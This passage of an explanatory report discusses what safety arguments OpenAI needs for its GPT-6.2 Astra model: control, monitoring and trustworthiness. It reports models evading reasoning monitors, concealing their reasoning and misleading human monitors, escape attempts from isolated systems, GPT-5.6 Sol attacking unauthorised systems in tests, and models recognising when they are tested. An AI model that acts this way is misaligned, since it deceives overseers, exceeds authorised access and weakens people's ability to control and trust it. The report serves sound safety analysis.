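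Safeguards on one model also can't stop people from using another. The National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models with cyber skills like Astra's to appear during 2027.

The AI Security Institute expected safeguards to be accompanied by a claim that the model could not cause the harm intentionally. OpenAI can hardly make that claim about Astra, because the company names unauthorised actions by the model itself as a separate route to cyber harm. OpenAI therefore also needs an argument based on control or trustworthiness.

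A control argument includes a narrower inability claim, that the model can't escape or hide from monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announces that the company has begun to use safety cases, and describes teams of its strongest models trying to break out of the isolated systems where it trains new ones. When they fail, the company still has to ask whether it brought out their full ability and whether they really tried. The claim about hiding is already getting weaker. OpenAI reported on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, although thezvi thinks monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions can still catch some sabotage.

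A week later, on 24 November, Axios reported similar concerns about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen sources described models that concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that, according to these sources, testers sometimes could not keep the systems under control. Because the sources are anonymous and the reports include no test figures, they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's own results, but they are consistent with them. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A developer that cancels a release still needs a safety argument for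 using the model internally.

To gather evidence of trustworthiness, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment that also contained systems they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. The next version did worse on a related measure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised.

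Good behaviour in tests is convincing only if the model can't tell tests from real use, or can't keep up a pretence when it can tell. This is another inability claim, and it is also getting harder to make, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers be required to prove their safeguards adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the first requirement would be evidence that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have needed its new argument before it trained Astra. Instead, it was still strengthening the safeguards after its tests suggested that the model might be Critical.
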